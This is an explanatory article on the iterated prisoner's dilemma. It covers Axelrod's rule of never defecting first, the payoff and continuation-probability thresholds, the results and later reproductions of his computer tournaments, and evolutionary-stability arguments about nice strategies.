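# The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Rule of Never Defecting First, in Game Theory and AI Research

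## The repeated game and what "never defect first" means

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff in any single round, but both players do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Game theorists have studied the game since 1950 as a simple model of dealings in which each side gains by cheating but both lose if both cheat, such as rival firms setting prices or states deciding on tariffs and arms. Artificial intelligence researchers use it to study how programs, trained agents and language models treat one another. Much of this work concerns whether a strategy is "nice", the political scientist Robert Axelrod's term for one that never defects before the other player has. A nice strategy won both computer tournaments that Axelrod ran around 1980, and many people have since taken niceness as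 advice for repeated dealings in general.

### A single round

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives a version in which a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor firearms charge. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing counts as defecting.

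*The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) replaced the prison terms with points, and its point values have become standard. The table shows the points a player earns for each combination of moves.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Player defects | T = 5 | P = 1 |

The letters stand for the reward for mutual cooperation, the sucker's payoff, the temptation to defect and the punishment for mutual defection. If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so game theorists say that defection dominates cooperation. Two players who care only about their own points will therefore both defect, and each will get 1 point when each could have had 3. Mutual defection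 is also the only Nash equilibrium of the single round, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone.

Any payoffs with T > R > P > S produce this dilemma. For the repeated game, theorists usually add the condition 2R > T + S (here, 6 > 5). Without it, two players could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by cooperating throughout. The model has few other requirements. Axelrod points out that the two players' payoffs need not be equal or even be in the same units. For example, a journalist may want a leaked story, while the official who leaks it wants favourable coverage.

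### Repetition and the chance of another round

When the players may meet again, a move can affect what the other player does later. A strategy is therefore a rule that gives either a move or a probability of cooperating after every possible history of the match. Each round can end in four ways, so there are 16 possible histories before the third round, and a three-round match allows about two million strategies that don't use chance.

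The length of the match matters as much as the payoffs. In the standard version, another round follows each round with a fixed probability δ, called the continuation probability. The match then lasts 1/(1−δ) rounds on average, which is two rounds at δ = 1/2 and ten at δ = 0.9. A player who earns 1 point in every round can expect a total of 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1−δ) points, so at δ = 0.9 steady mutual cooperation is worth 30 points and steady mutual defection 10. Axelrod writes w instead of δ and also uses it to account for impatience, since people tend to value a gain tomorrow less than the same gain today. The formulas are the same under either interpretation. They require that no round is known in advance to be the last, because players have a reason to defect in a known last round, which can in turn give them a reason to defect in every earlier round.

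Axelrod's basic game also leaves out much that people rely on in practice. The players cannot make binding promises, leave the match or change the payoffs. Each can judge the other only by its past moves in their match, not by how it has treated third parties.

Under these conditions, and with δ high enough, no strategy is best against every opponent. Axelrod proves this with two opponents. One defects in every round, and the best reply is to do the same. The other cooperates until its opponent defects once and then defects forever, and the best reply is never to defect. These best replies differ in the first round, before the player has any evidence about which opponent it is facing. Any argument for niceness must therefore assume something about the opponent.

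### Nice, retaliatory, forgiving

Strategies can be classified mainly by three properties. A nice strategy never defects before the other player has defected. A retaliatory strategy answers a defection with defection. A forgiving strategy can return to cooperation after the other player has defected. Five simple strategies show how these properties combine.

| Strategy | Rule | Nice | Retaliatory | Forgiving |
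|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperate in every round | Yes | No | Yes, trivially |
| Tit for tat | Cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate until the other player defects once, then defect for ever | Yes | Yes | No |
| Suspicious tit for tat | Defect first, then copy the other player's last move | No | Yes | Yes |
| Always defect | Defect in every round | No | Only trivially | No |

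An entry is trivial when the strategy meets the definition without responding to its opponent's moves. The always-defect strategy defects after its opponent defects, but it also defects after its opponent cooperates, so the opponent gains nothing by cooperating.

Tit for tat and suspicious tit for tat are more alike than their places in the table suggest. *Direct Reciprocity*, a chapter of an online textbook on game theory, describes simple strategies by two numbers: the probability of cooperating after the other player has cooperated, and the probability of cooperating after the other player has defected. Always cooperate is (1, 1), always defect is (0, 0), and both tit for tat and suspicious tit for tat are (1, 0). The two respond to every move identically, and suspicious tit for tat fails to be nice only because it opens with a defection.

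A strategy is nice if it would cooperate after any history without a defection, and a single match may never show whether it would. A strategy set to defect in round fifty is not nice, but nobody could tell from a match that stops after round twenty. Nice strategies are just as hard to tell apart from one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that tit for tat cannot distinguish between them. A tit-for-tat player sees unbroken cooperation from both always cooperate and grim trigger, and never learns that a defection would have gone unpunished by always cooperate but ended all cooperation from grim trigger.

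### What follows a first defection

Two nice players always cooperate with each other, because neither will defect first. Both cooperate in the first round, since nobody has defected yet, and the same reasoning applies to every later round. Each earns 3 points a round. It makes no difference how harshly either strategy would respond to a defection, because neither player ever defects.

Once a player defects, the outcome depends on how harshly or leniently the players respond. With δ = 0.9, a nice player would earn 30 points against always cooperate, tit for tat or grim trigger. Suspicious tit for tat earns 32 against always cooperate, with 5 in the first round and 3 in every round after, so it gains 2 points by defecting first. Against tit for tat, each player copies the other's previous move, so they take turns defecting, and suspicious tit for tat earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a total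 of 26.3. Against grim trigger it earns 5, then 0, then 1 in every remaining round, for a total of 13.1. Two suspicious players both defect in the first round and keep copying that defection, so each earns 1 point a round, for a total of 10. Tit for tat would have earned 23.7 against a suspicious player.

Suspicious tit for tat outscores tit for tat against only two of the five opponents, always cooperate and always defect. Against always defect it gains just one point, finishing with 10 to tit for tat's 9, because tit for tat loses the first round.

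### When defecting first does not pay

These totals assume a single value of δ. In general, how high δ must be before defecting first no longer raises a player's total payoff depends on how the other player retaliates. Grim trigger is the easier case.

A player who always cooperates with grim trigger earns R in every round, worth R/(1−δ). A player who defects gets T once. After that grim trigger defects for ever, the best reply is to defect as well, and the player earns P in every later round. That is worth T + δP/(1−δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

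R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ).

Multiplying by (1−δ) and collecting terms gives δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P), which is (5−3)/(5−1) = 1/2. A player who defects gains 2 points now but loses 2 points in every later round, getting 1 instead of 3. Defection therefore breaks even when the expected number of later rounds is one, which is the case at δ = 1/2. Waiting to defect does not help either, because after mutual cooperation each round offers the same choice as the first.

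Tit for tat is more lenient than grim trigger, which gives the other player an extra option. Defecting for ever earns the same against both strategies, so it is no better than cooperating when δ ≥ 1/2. But a player can also defect once, then cooperate while tit for tat defects in return, after which both cooperate again. The player gains T−R = 2 points in the round of the defection and loses R−S = 3 points in the next round, if there is one. Defecting once is therefore no better than cooperating throughout only when 3δ ≥ 2.

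If defecting once and then returning to cooperation raises a player's total payoff against tit for tat, repeating that pattern raises it further, so the player alternates between defection and cooperation. Alternation earns T + δS + δ²T + …, or (T + δS)/(1−δ²), while constant cooperation earns R/(1−δ). Cooperation does at least as well when R(1+δ) ≥ T + δS, or δ ≥ (T−R)/(R−S) = 2/3. Axelrod shows that the only deviations to check are constant defection and alternation, because tit for tat depends only on the last move and a best response to it can therefore repeat in a cycle of at most two moves.

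| δ | Always cooperating with tit for tat | Always defecting | Alternating, defection first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 2/3 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 26.3 |

(Axelrod gives 6.2 for alternation at 0.3. This looks like a slip, since the formula behind the 26.3 yields 5.5 there, and it does not change the ranking.)

In the row for 0.6, permanent defection already does worse than cooperation, so grim trigger would keep the other player cooperating, but the best reply to tit for tat is to defect every second round. Because tit for tat forgives, a player loses less by defecting first, and the future has to be longer to deter it.

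Against always cooperate, no δ is high enough to make cooperation the best reply, because defecting earns 5 in every round instead of 3. Axelrod generalizes this. A nice strategy can hold its place in a population only if the very first defection provokes it, meaning that it has some chance of defecting in reply later. Otherwise a newcomer could defect only in the round that goes unanswered, cooperate in the others and come out ahead. The reply need not be one for one. Axelrod quotes a British officer of the First World War who took over a quiet sector of trench from French troops. The French never fired first, but they returned two shots for every one they received.

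### Many equilibria

When δ is at least 2/3, two tit-for-tat players are in a Nash equilibrium, so neither can gain by switching to any other strategy. The same is true of two grim-trigger players when δ is at least 1/2. These results show that self-interested players can sustain cooperation if the future matters enough to them, but they don't show that such players will cooperate.

Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium at every value of δ. If the other player is certain to defect, cooperating earns 0 instead of 1 and brings no later benefit. Many arrangements between constant cooperation and constant defection can also be equilibria. Suppose two players take turns defecting, one in odd rounds and the other in even rounds, and each will defect forever if the other departs from the schedule. At δ = 0.9, the one who defects first expects 26.3 points and the other expects 23.7.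 A player who defects out of turn gets 10. Neither gains by deviating, even though the schedule calls for a defection in the opening round.

The general result is the folk theorem. If players care enough about the future, any pattern of play that gives each player a higher average payoff than the others could hold that player down to can be an equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game. In the prisoner's dilemma that minimum is 1 point a round, because a player who always defects gets at least that much. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, give a short proof of the basic version. The players follow an agreed pattern until one of them departs from it, and the others then hold that player to the minimum forever. If the players care enough about later rounds, this loss outweighs any gain from departing. Grim trigger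 is this construction with permanent cooperation as the agreed pattern. It follows, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, that for any fraction between none and all, some equilibrium has the players cooperating with each other in that fraction of the rounds.

So a long future allows niceness but doesn't guarantee it. The equilibrium two players reach depends on what each expects the other to do, and the payoffs and δ don't determine those expectations.

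Tit for tat is also generally not subgame perfect. A Nash equilibrium only requires strategies to be best replies along the path that play actually takes. Subgame perfection, Selten's stricter standard, requires them to be best replies after every possible history, including histories that should never occur. Two grim-trigger players meet this standard once δ reaches 1/2, because the permanent defection they threaten is itself an equilibrium. To see why tit for tat generally fails it, suppose one of two tit-for-tat players has defected once. If the other retaliates, the two fall into the alternation described above, worth 26.3 points to the retaliator at δ = 0.9. If the other cooperates anyway, both return to mutual cooperation, worth 30. This is the same comparison that produced the threshold of 2/3. Whenever δ is above that threshold, so that tit for tat strictly deters a first defection,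 a player facing such a defection would do better not to punish it. Defenders of tit for tat can reply that the threat sustains cooperation as long as it never has to be carried out. That is true, but the strategy's stability then depends on players following their rule even when doing so lowers their score.

### A property, a piece of advice, a norm

"Never defecting first" can mean different things. In the strict sense, it is a property of a strategy, called niceness, that anyone can check by reading the strategy's rule, without knowing the payoffs, the length of the match or the opponent. Calling a strategy nice doesn't mean recommending it. Always cooperate and grim trigger are equally nice, although the first is easy to exploit and the second never forgives a defection.

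"Don't be the first to defect" is also one of Axelrod's four pieces of advice to players, along with not envying the other player's score, reciprocating both cooperation and defection, and not being too clever. The advice is meant to help the player who follows it score well, and it has no particular moral standing. For example, two companies that tacitly agree to keep their prices high are following it at their customers' expense.

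The advice is prudential, so it fails when its conditions fail. Axelrod gives two such cases. The first is when the players don't expect to deal with each other for much longer. When a manufacturer is about to go under, even good customers stop paying for goods already delivered and claim that they are defective, because they don't expect to need that supplier again. The second is when no one else reciprocates, since a lone cooperator among players who always defect can only lose.

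A few reciprocators can change that, however. At δ = 0.9, a tit-for-tat player earns 30 points against another tit-for-tat player and 9 against a player who always defects, while defectors earn 10 against each other. If a small group of tit-for-tat players play a share p of their matches among themselves, they do better than the surrounding defectors when 30p + 9(1−p) > 10, so p must exceed just under 5 percent. At δ = 1/2, p must exceed 20 percent.

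An individual who is unsure about a stranger faces a slightly different calculation, because defecting also earns 14 points from a tit-for-tat opponent. If the stranger either plays tit for tat or always defects, tit for tat is the better of those two strategies once the chance of meeting a reciprocator passes 1 in 17, or about 6 percent. The threshold is this low because tit for tat scores only 1 point less than always defecting when the stranger is a defector, but 16 points more when the stranger is a reciprocator. This calculation leaves out strangers who always cooperate. The more of them there are, the weaker the prudential case for tit for tat becomes, because they never retaliate against defection.

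Niceness can also be a norm, something that a group expects of its members and enforces. Axelrod's *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986) defines a norm by behaviour. It exists to the extent that people usually act in a certain way and are often punished when seen acting differently, so a norm can be strong or weak, and can grow or decay. Philosophers tend to start from expectations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, they represent norms as equilibria of games, sustained by self-fulfilling beliefs. This fits well with the folk theorem, which allows many equilibria but doesn't determine which one a group will reach. That depends on what people expect of each other. If everyone in a group expects strangers to cooperate at first and to retaliate if wronged, it is sensible to cooperate first, and doing so confirms the expectation. An expectation of betrayal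 is just as self-confirming, because it leads people to defect.

The norm and the advice differ in who punishes defection. In the two-player game only the victim can retaliate, and only if the match continues, which is why the advice depended on δ. Enforcement by others works even in a match that ends at once. If onlookers impose a penalty of more than 2 points on anyone who defects first, the 5 points for defecting fall below the 3 points for cooperating, and the length of the match no longer matters. But the basic game has no onlookers, and where they do exist, they have to see what happened and be willing to punish it even at a loss to themselves.

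Diamond dealers, who exchange goods worth millions on a verbal pledge and a handshake, could be following the rule for either reason. Axelrod gives the prudential explanation that the dealers know they will meet again and again. If other dealers also refused to trade with a cheat, even two people who expected to do business only once would have a prudential reason to keep their word.

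## Axelrod's computer tournaments and their 2025 reproduction

Axelrod's advice came from two tournaments in which computer programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. No strategy is best against every opponent, so Axelrod had other people submit the programs and looked at which ones did well against the whole field.

### The first tournament

Fourteen specialists from several disciplines each sent in a program. Every program played 200 rounds against each of the others, against a copy of itself and against a program that chose its moves at random. The entrants knew these rules in advance, including the number of rounds. The program with the most total points over its 15 matches won, even if opponents had outscored it in individual matches. Two programs that cooperated throughout their match would get 600 points each, and two that always defected would get 200 each.

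*Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) offered the results as a "primer" on playing the game effectively. Tit for tat, written by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest program entered and came first. The averages below come from the full score table in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (2015), by Amnon Rapoport (a different Rapoport), Seale and Colman.

| Rank | Program (by author) | Average points per match | Nice, by Axelrod's count |
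|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tit for tat (Anatol Rapoport) | 504 | Yes |
| 2 | Tideman and Chieruzzi | 500 | Yes |
| 3 | Nydegger | 486 | Yes |
| 4 | Grofman | 482 | Yes |
| 5 | Shubik | 481 | Yes |
| 6 | Stein and Rapoport | 478 | Yes |
| 7 | Friedman (grim trigger) | 473 | Yes |
| 8 | Davis | 472 | Yes |
| 9 | Graaskamp | 401 | No |
| 10 | Downing | 391 | No |
| 11 | Feld | 328 | No |
| 12 | Joss | 304 | No |
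| 13 | Tullock | 301 | No |
| 14 | Name withheld | 282 | No |
| 15 | Random | 276 | No |

The eight nice programs took the first eight places, and the lowest of them averaged 71 points a match more than the best of the rest. Most of that lead came from their matches with each other, in which each scored about 600 points a match. Davis's program scored 4,790 of its 7,077 points in its eight matches against nice programs (including its own copy), while Joss's program scored only 2,095 against the same eight opponents. The nice programs did so well partly because they made up more than half of the field.

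Two of the eight were not nice in the strict sense, because they defected first, though only when the match was nearly over. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program and Stein and Rapoport's each beat tit for tat by 600 to 595. A program would get this result if it cooperated for 198 rounds and defected in the last two, scoring 5 points and then 1 while tit for tat scored 0 and then 1. Both programs also scored 596 against their own copies, which fits the same pattern.

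### One defection and its echo

Joss's program was an attempt to improve on tit for tat with occasional defections. It copied the other player's last move, except that it answered about one in ten cooperations with a defection. Here is how a match against tit for tat goes if the program's first unprovoked defection comes in round 4 and its second in round 9.

| Round | Tit for tat | Joss | Points (tit for tat, Joss) |
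|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 each round |
| 4 | Cooperates | Defects, unprovoked | 0, 5 |
| 5 | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 6 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 |
| 7 | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 8 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 |
| 9 | Defects | Defects, unprovoked | 1, 1 |
| 10 onwards | Defects | Defects | 1, 1 each round |

After the defection in round 4, the players take turns defecting, as tit for tat and suspicious tit for tat do, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. The second unprovoked defection is much worse because it comes in a round when Joss was due to cooperate, so both players defect at once. Each then copies the other, and neither cooperates again.

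Joss makes unprovoked defections at a rate of one in ten, so the first comes around round 10 on average and the second about twenty rounds later. That leaves some 170 rounds of mutual defection. The expected totals are about 244 points for tit for tat and 249 for Joss, and in the tournament they averaged 225 and 230. Joss outscored tit for tat by the 5 points it earned from its first defection, but scored 370 fewer points than it could have by cooperating throughout. Two copies of Joss playing each other did no better, scoring 224 points each.

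### Axelrod's reasons, and how far the scores bear them out

Axelrod attributed tit for tat's success to its being nice, retaliatory, forgiving and clear. Being nice avoids the kind of needless trouble Joss got into. Retaliation discourages an opponent from continuing to defect, and forgiveness lets cooperation resume. Clarity lets the other player recognize tit for tat and see that cooperating with it is worthwhile.

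Friedman's program was grim trigger, which differs from tit for tat only in never forgiving, so comparing their scores shows the effect of forgiveness. Against Downing's program, which kept estimating how far its opponent responded to its moves, tit for tat scored 597 and grim trigger 207. Against the random program, tit for tat scored 441 and grim trigger 598, because forgiving an opponent gains nothing if its moves don't depend on yours. On balance, forgiveness still helped in this field.

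Tit for tat won the tournament without outscoring any opponent in a match, which is the basis for the advice not to be envious. It can never outscore an opponent because it defects only after the opponent has defected. Feld's program outscored 12 of its opponents, more than any other program did, but finished eleventh.

Rapoport and colleagues argue that these results depend heavily on the design of the tournament. Axelrod had already noticed that two "kingmakers", the programs of Downing and Graaskamp, largely determined the ranking of the nice programs. According to the published scores, Nydegger's program would have come first if Downing's had been left out, and Tideman and Chieruzzi's would have come first if Graaskamp's had been. In both cases the nice programs would still have taken all the top places.

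Rapoport and colleagues also recalculated the tournament in two stages, splitting the 15 programs into three groups of five and sending each group's winner to a final. They did this for all 756,756 possible splits. Tit for tat won 11 percent of these tournaments, Tideman and Chieruzzi's program 30 percent, and Stein and Rapoport's 24.8 percent. Together, the eight programs that Axelrod counted as nice won 99.7 percent.

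The two programs that overtook tit for tat here are the two that defected in the last two rounds. In a final among three programs that otherwise cooperate, the scores are so close that a few points gained at the end can decide the result. If the top eight programs play only each other, Stein and Rapoport's program outscores tit for tat by 4,794 points to 4,790. The re-analysis is therefore good evidence that tit for tat does not win in every setting, but it provides little evidence against niceness, except in the closing rounds of a match whose length both sides know.

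Rapoport and colleagues also object that tit for tat comes last when the programs are ranked by matches won. This objection is weak, because a player's goal in the game is to earn points, not to earn more than the opponent. Their objection to the choice of payoffs is more serious. They suspect that tit for tat would not have won if a single defection had gained or lost as much as hundreds of rounds of cooperation, and they cite simulations by Tobias Kretz in which different payoffs produced different winners.

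### The second tournament, run again

Axelrod sent the results and an analysis to the entrants of a second tournament, which was also open to readers of computer hobbyist magazines. It had 63 programs, including the random one. This time nobody could plan for the last round, because the rules gave each move a 0.00346 chance of being the last. In practice, Axelrod drew five match lengths beforehand and used the same five for every pair.

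Tit for tat won again. Nice programs again tended to do better, though the division was no longer perfect. Axelrod reports that the top fifteen programs were all nice except the one in eighth place, and that only one of the bottom fifteen was nice. He also calculated what would have happened if one of five representative types of opponent had been five times as common. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, tit for tat came first in all but one of these hypothetical tournaments.

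The code of the first tournament is lost. For the second, the University of Michigan had kept the entrants' Fortran programs online, but not the program that ran the matches. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the code to compile on modern machines. They also wrote an interface that lets Axelrod-Python, an open collection of strategies and tournament software, call each program as its author had written it. Axelrod's paper lists only four of the five match lengths: 63, 77, 151 and 308 rounds. Since it gives the average as 151, the fifth must be 156.

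Axelrod had played the tournament once, with five matches for each pair. Knight and colleagues played it 25,000 times. Tit for tat came first on average, with 2.878 points a round, and the program that had finished last in 1980 finished last again. Forty of the 63 programs changed rank, most by one to three places. Danny Champion's program changed the most among those near the top, dropping from second to twelfth. Its code failed to reset a counter between matches. Knight and colleagues corrected the error, but nobody knows whether it affected the original result.

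Tit for tat won about 63 percent of the 25,000 runs. Otto Borufsen's program, third in the original tournament, won 31 percent. It plays much like tit for tat but can escape mutual defection and alternating echoes of defection. Every 25 rounds it also checks whether its opponent looks random or persistently hostile, and if so it switches to defection. With different random numbers in 1980, Borufsen's program might have won and become famous instead of tit for tat.

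The reproduction also shows what kind of field this was. The programs cooperated in 75 percent of all moves, and the best ones cooperated almost without a break when they met each other. Knight and colleagues don't find this surprising. Entrants knew that tit for tat had won the first time, and many wrote programs that resembled it or were meant to get along with it. (A cooperation rate is not a measure of niceness. Tit for tat, which never defects first, cooperated in only 92 percent of its moves because it had defections to answer.)

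To test how much tit for tat's success depended on the other entrants, Knight and colleagues added newcomers from the 209 strategies in the library that had not taken part in 1980. They worked out the result for every possible choice of one, two, three or four newcomers, nearly 79 million tournaments in all. Tit for tat won 85 percent of the tournaments with one newcomer, 72 percent with two, 61 percent with three and 75 percent with four.

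When all 209 extra strategies were added, for a total of 272, the best of the original programs was Borufsen's, in sixteenth place, and tit for tat finished below it. Most of the leaders were strategies that a computer had trained against the library. Knight and colleagues conclude that the original tournament was especially favourable to tit for tat. The top strategies in the larger field still cooperated strongly with each other, but they also seem to have exploited weaker opponents, which tit for tat never does.

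### Niceness in 45,600 tournaments

Because the larger tournament still tested only one field of strategies, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) varied the field in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*. From 195 strategies in the same library, they drew a random selection of between 3 and 195, along with a match length of up to 200 rounds, and repeated this about 11,400 times. Each selection played four tournaments: one like Axelrod's first, one with noise (some moves were reversed), one in which matches could end after any round, and one with both changes, for a total of about 45,600 tournaments.

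No strategy did well in all four kinds of tournament. Tit for tat's median finish in the plain tournaments was about a third of the way down the field, according to an earlier version of the work, *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020).

Glynatsi and colleagues still recommend being nice, but only when there is no noise or when matches are long. In the plain tournaments, strategies that more reliably kept cooperating after a round of mutual cooperation tended to finish higher, with a rank correlation of 0.5. This tendency to keep cooperating is close to a measure of niceness, since any first defection after the opening round must follow a round in which both players cooperated. With noise the correlation fell to 0.2, and with both noise and uncertain endings it disappeared. The last result comes from only 117 tournaments, because Glynatsi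 and colleagues excluded those with implausibly high rates of noise or early ending.

The effect of match length agrees with the thresholds for δ. In the earlier version, Glynatsi and Knight let the chance of a match ending after each round range from 0 to 1, so δ was below 1/2 in about half of the tournaments. At such values, defecting first scores higher than cooperating even against grim trigger, and always defect had the second-best median finish of all 195 strategies. When they kept only the tournaments in which the chance of a match ending after each round was below 10 percent, always defect dropped out of the top fifteen and grim trigger entered it.

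Glynatsi and colleagues depart most from Axelrod on envy, advising players to be "a little bit envious". They compared each strategy's play with that of extortion strategies, which keep their own gains above the opponent's, and found that tournament winners showed some of this behaviour, though less than true extortioners. In tournaments without noise, many winners tended to defect again after a defection went unpunished. Glynatsi and colleagues think that such strategies exploit weak opponents and cooperate with strong ones. They base this on an earlier study of the trained strategies, because they did not record individual matches themselves.

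This advice is hard to reconcile with the advice to be nice. A player who never defects first cannot find out whether an opponent would tolerate it, and so can exploit only opponents who have already defected. Some of the best strategies did probe their opponents. In a sample result that Glynatsi and colleagues print, the winning strategy defected after 16 percent of the rounds in which both players had cooperated, while three of the next four never did so.

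Glynatsi and colleagues also reject Axelrod's warning against cleverness, since complicated strategies filled most of the top places. They add a new recommendation to cooperate about as often as the rest of the field does. Winners tended to cooperate at close to the average rate, and tit for tat does this automatically by copying its opponent's last move. They suggest this may explain its early success.

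These results all come from one library of strategies, whose contributors were often trying to beat what was already in it. Selecting strategies at random from the library cannot remove a bias in the library. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of somebody adding a thousand slightly different strategies that almost always cooperate. The average rate of cooperation would rise sharply, and successful strategies might no longer match it.

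### A team that recognized its own members

In 2004 the organizers of a tournament for the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's book let each entrant submit several programs. A group from the Technical University of Graz tried to enter more than 10,000, but the organizers refused most of them. A group from the University of Southampton also entered many programs, though fewer, and won. The Stanford Encyclopedia says that more than half of the 223 accepted programs came from the Southampton team, while Glynatsi and Knight say that the team had 60 out of 233 and took the top three places.

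In its purest form, the scheme has one master program and many helpers. Every member of the team opens its matches with the same short sequence of cooperations and defections. When a helper detects the sequence from the master, it cooperates for the rest of the match while the master defects, so the master scores 5 points a round and the helper scores none. When a helper doesn't detect the sequence, it defects from then on to hold down the scores of the master's rivals. Against programs outside the team, the master plays a sensible strategy such as tit for tat.

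If a quarter of the master's opponents are helpers and it averages 2.5 points a round against everyone else, its overall average is about 3.1, more than a program could get by cooperating with the entire field. The helpers finish near the bottom, but the ranking has no penalty for that.

A team like this cannot be nice. Two nice programs always cooperate with each other, so a member that never defected first would look just like tit for tat. The identifying sequence therefore has to contain an unprovoked defection, which provokes the usual retaliation from outsiders. A longer sequence reduces the risk of mistaken identity but uses up more rounds. The Southampton group also won the events with noise, by adapting the error-correcting codes that engineers use to send messages over unreliable channels.

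The helpers would die out in any setting where low scorers disappear, and the master would then have to face its rivals without them. But recognition can help strategies even when none of them sacrifices its score. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) simulated populations in which strategies spread or died out according to their scores. Some of the strategies they trained for this setting developed "handshakes" without being designed to, and these were the best at resisting invaders.

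The anniversary events also included a tournament close to Axelrod's original design. Tit for tat came fourteenth out of fifty. The winner, Jiawei Li's Adaptive Pavlov, played tit for tat for six rounds, used the replies to classify its opponent, and then switched to the best response to that type. Tit for tat gets the same replies from every nice opponent, so Li's program could not identify unconditional cooperators and exploit them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the program won only because Li had guessed correctly that few unconditional cooperators would enter.

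### Do nice strategies last?

These results depend on which programs were entered. Evolutionary models try to reduce that dependence by making strategies more common when they score above the population's average and rarer when they score below it. Axelrod ran the second tournament's programs through this process. After a thousand generations, tit for tat was the most common and was still growing faster than any other. Researchers have disputed ever since whether this supports any general conclusion about tit for tat or about niceness.

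Part of the dispute is over what "stable" means. In the strictest sense, a strategy is evolutionarily stable if a population that uses it will drive out any small group of newcomers. Tit for tat fails this test. In a tit-for-tat population, a player who always cooperates scores the same as everyone else, so the population doesn't drive it out. Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum showed that no pure strategy, meaning one that never chooses at random, is evolutionarily stable in the repeated game.

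Two kinds of newcomer can together destabilize a population of tit for tat players. Suppose δ is 0.9 and nearly everyone plays tit for tat. A few newcomers play suspicious tit for tat, which opens with a defection, and a few play tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. Tit for tat and tit for two tats both earn 30 points against each other and against their own kind. Against a suspicious player, tit for tat gets into an echo of alternating defections and earns 23.7, while tit for two tats keeps cooperating after the opening defection and earns 27. As long as some suspicious players remain, tit for two tats gains on tit for tat.

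The same method works against other pure strategies, using two newcomers. The first behaves exactly like the natives until a particular departure from normal play occurs. The second makes that departure and then rewards the first newcomer's response. The argument assumes that any strategy may appear, that different newcomers may arrive together, that nobody makes mistakes, and that the future is long enough for the reward to matter. It applies equally to always defect and tit for tat, so it gives no reason to prefer nasty strategies to nice ones.

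Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak replied with a weaker standard, which the Stanford Encyclopedia describes. A strategy meets it if a small group of newcomers cannot wipe out the natives who play it, even if the two groups coexist. Many strategies pass, including always defect, and some of them can support any level of cooperation. Bendor and Swistak then compared the strategies that pass by how large an invasion each can withstand.

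A small group of tit-for-tat players can invade a population that always defects. At δ = 0.9, if everyone meets at random, the newcomers outscore the defectors once they make up more than 1/17 of the population, which is also the threshold for cooperating with a stranger. The longer the future, the smaller the share they need. A tit-for-tat population holds out until defectors make up 16/17 of it.

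Other invaders are harder to resist than plain defectors, and Bendor and Swistak proved that no strategy can resist every invading group that makes up half the population. But nice strategies that answer each defection at once can resist any group up to a size that approaches half as δ approaches 1. Bendor and Swistak also proved a partial converse, that any strategy approaching this limit must cooperate with its own kind in all but a finite number of rounds of an endless game. These results are the most precise defence of Axelrod's first two qualities, but they don't support forgiveness, because they cover grim trigger, which never forgives, as well as tit for tat.

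The result assumes that the future is very long, that nobody makes mistakes, and that the population faces only one invasion. Newcomers who do no worse than the natives can settle and multiply by chance, so a series of small invasions could wear down a population that would have survived any one of them. Unconditional cooperators can enter a tit-for-tat population this way, and once there are enough of them, defectors can exploit them.

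The economist Ken Binmore, in a review of Axelrod's later book *The Complexity of Cooperation*, agrees that evolution is the right way to study which of the many equilibria a population will reach, and credits Axelrod with directing game theorists to that question. But Binmore thinks the tournaments prove far less than people believe. Game theorists had known since the early 1950s that a long future can sustain full cooperation. In Axelrod's evolutionary simulation, tit for tat ended with only a little more than a sixth of the population, as part of a surviving mixture of strategies. Bruce Linster later tried all possible starting proportions of the 63 programs and found tit for tat the most common survivor in about a quarter of cases. When Linster began with the 26 simplest strategies, those that a machine with at most two internal states can carry out, grim trigger usually ended up with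 more than half of the population.

Binmore also endorses John Nachbar's technical objection that Axelrod fixed the match lengths beforehand, so the simulation was of a game with a definite end, in which no cooperative strategy is an equilibrium. This turned out to make little difference, as none of the 63 programs tried to exploit the end, and Linster got similar results with an endless game.

Most of these points count against tit for tat but not against niceness, since grim trigger is also nice. Binmore's case against niceness rests on simulations by Daniel Probst, in which new strategies kept appearing over very long runs. Axelrod had run similar simulations, 40 runs of 50 generations each, and found "mean" strategies thriving at the end of 11 of them. He thought this was temporary and would end when the mean strategies ran out of victims. In Probst's longer runs, nice reciprocators did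 well only for a time before mean strategies took over.

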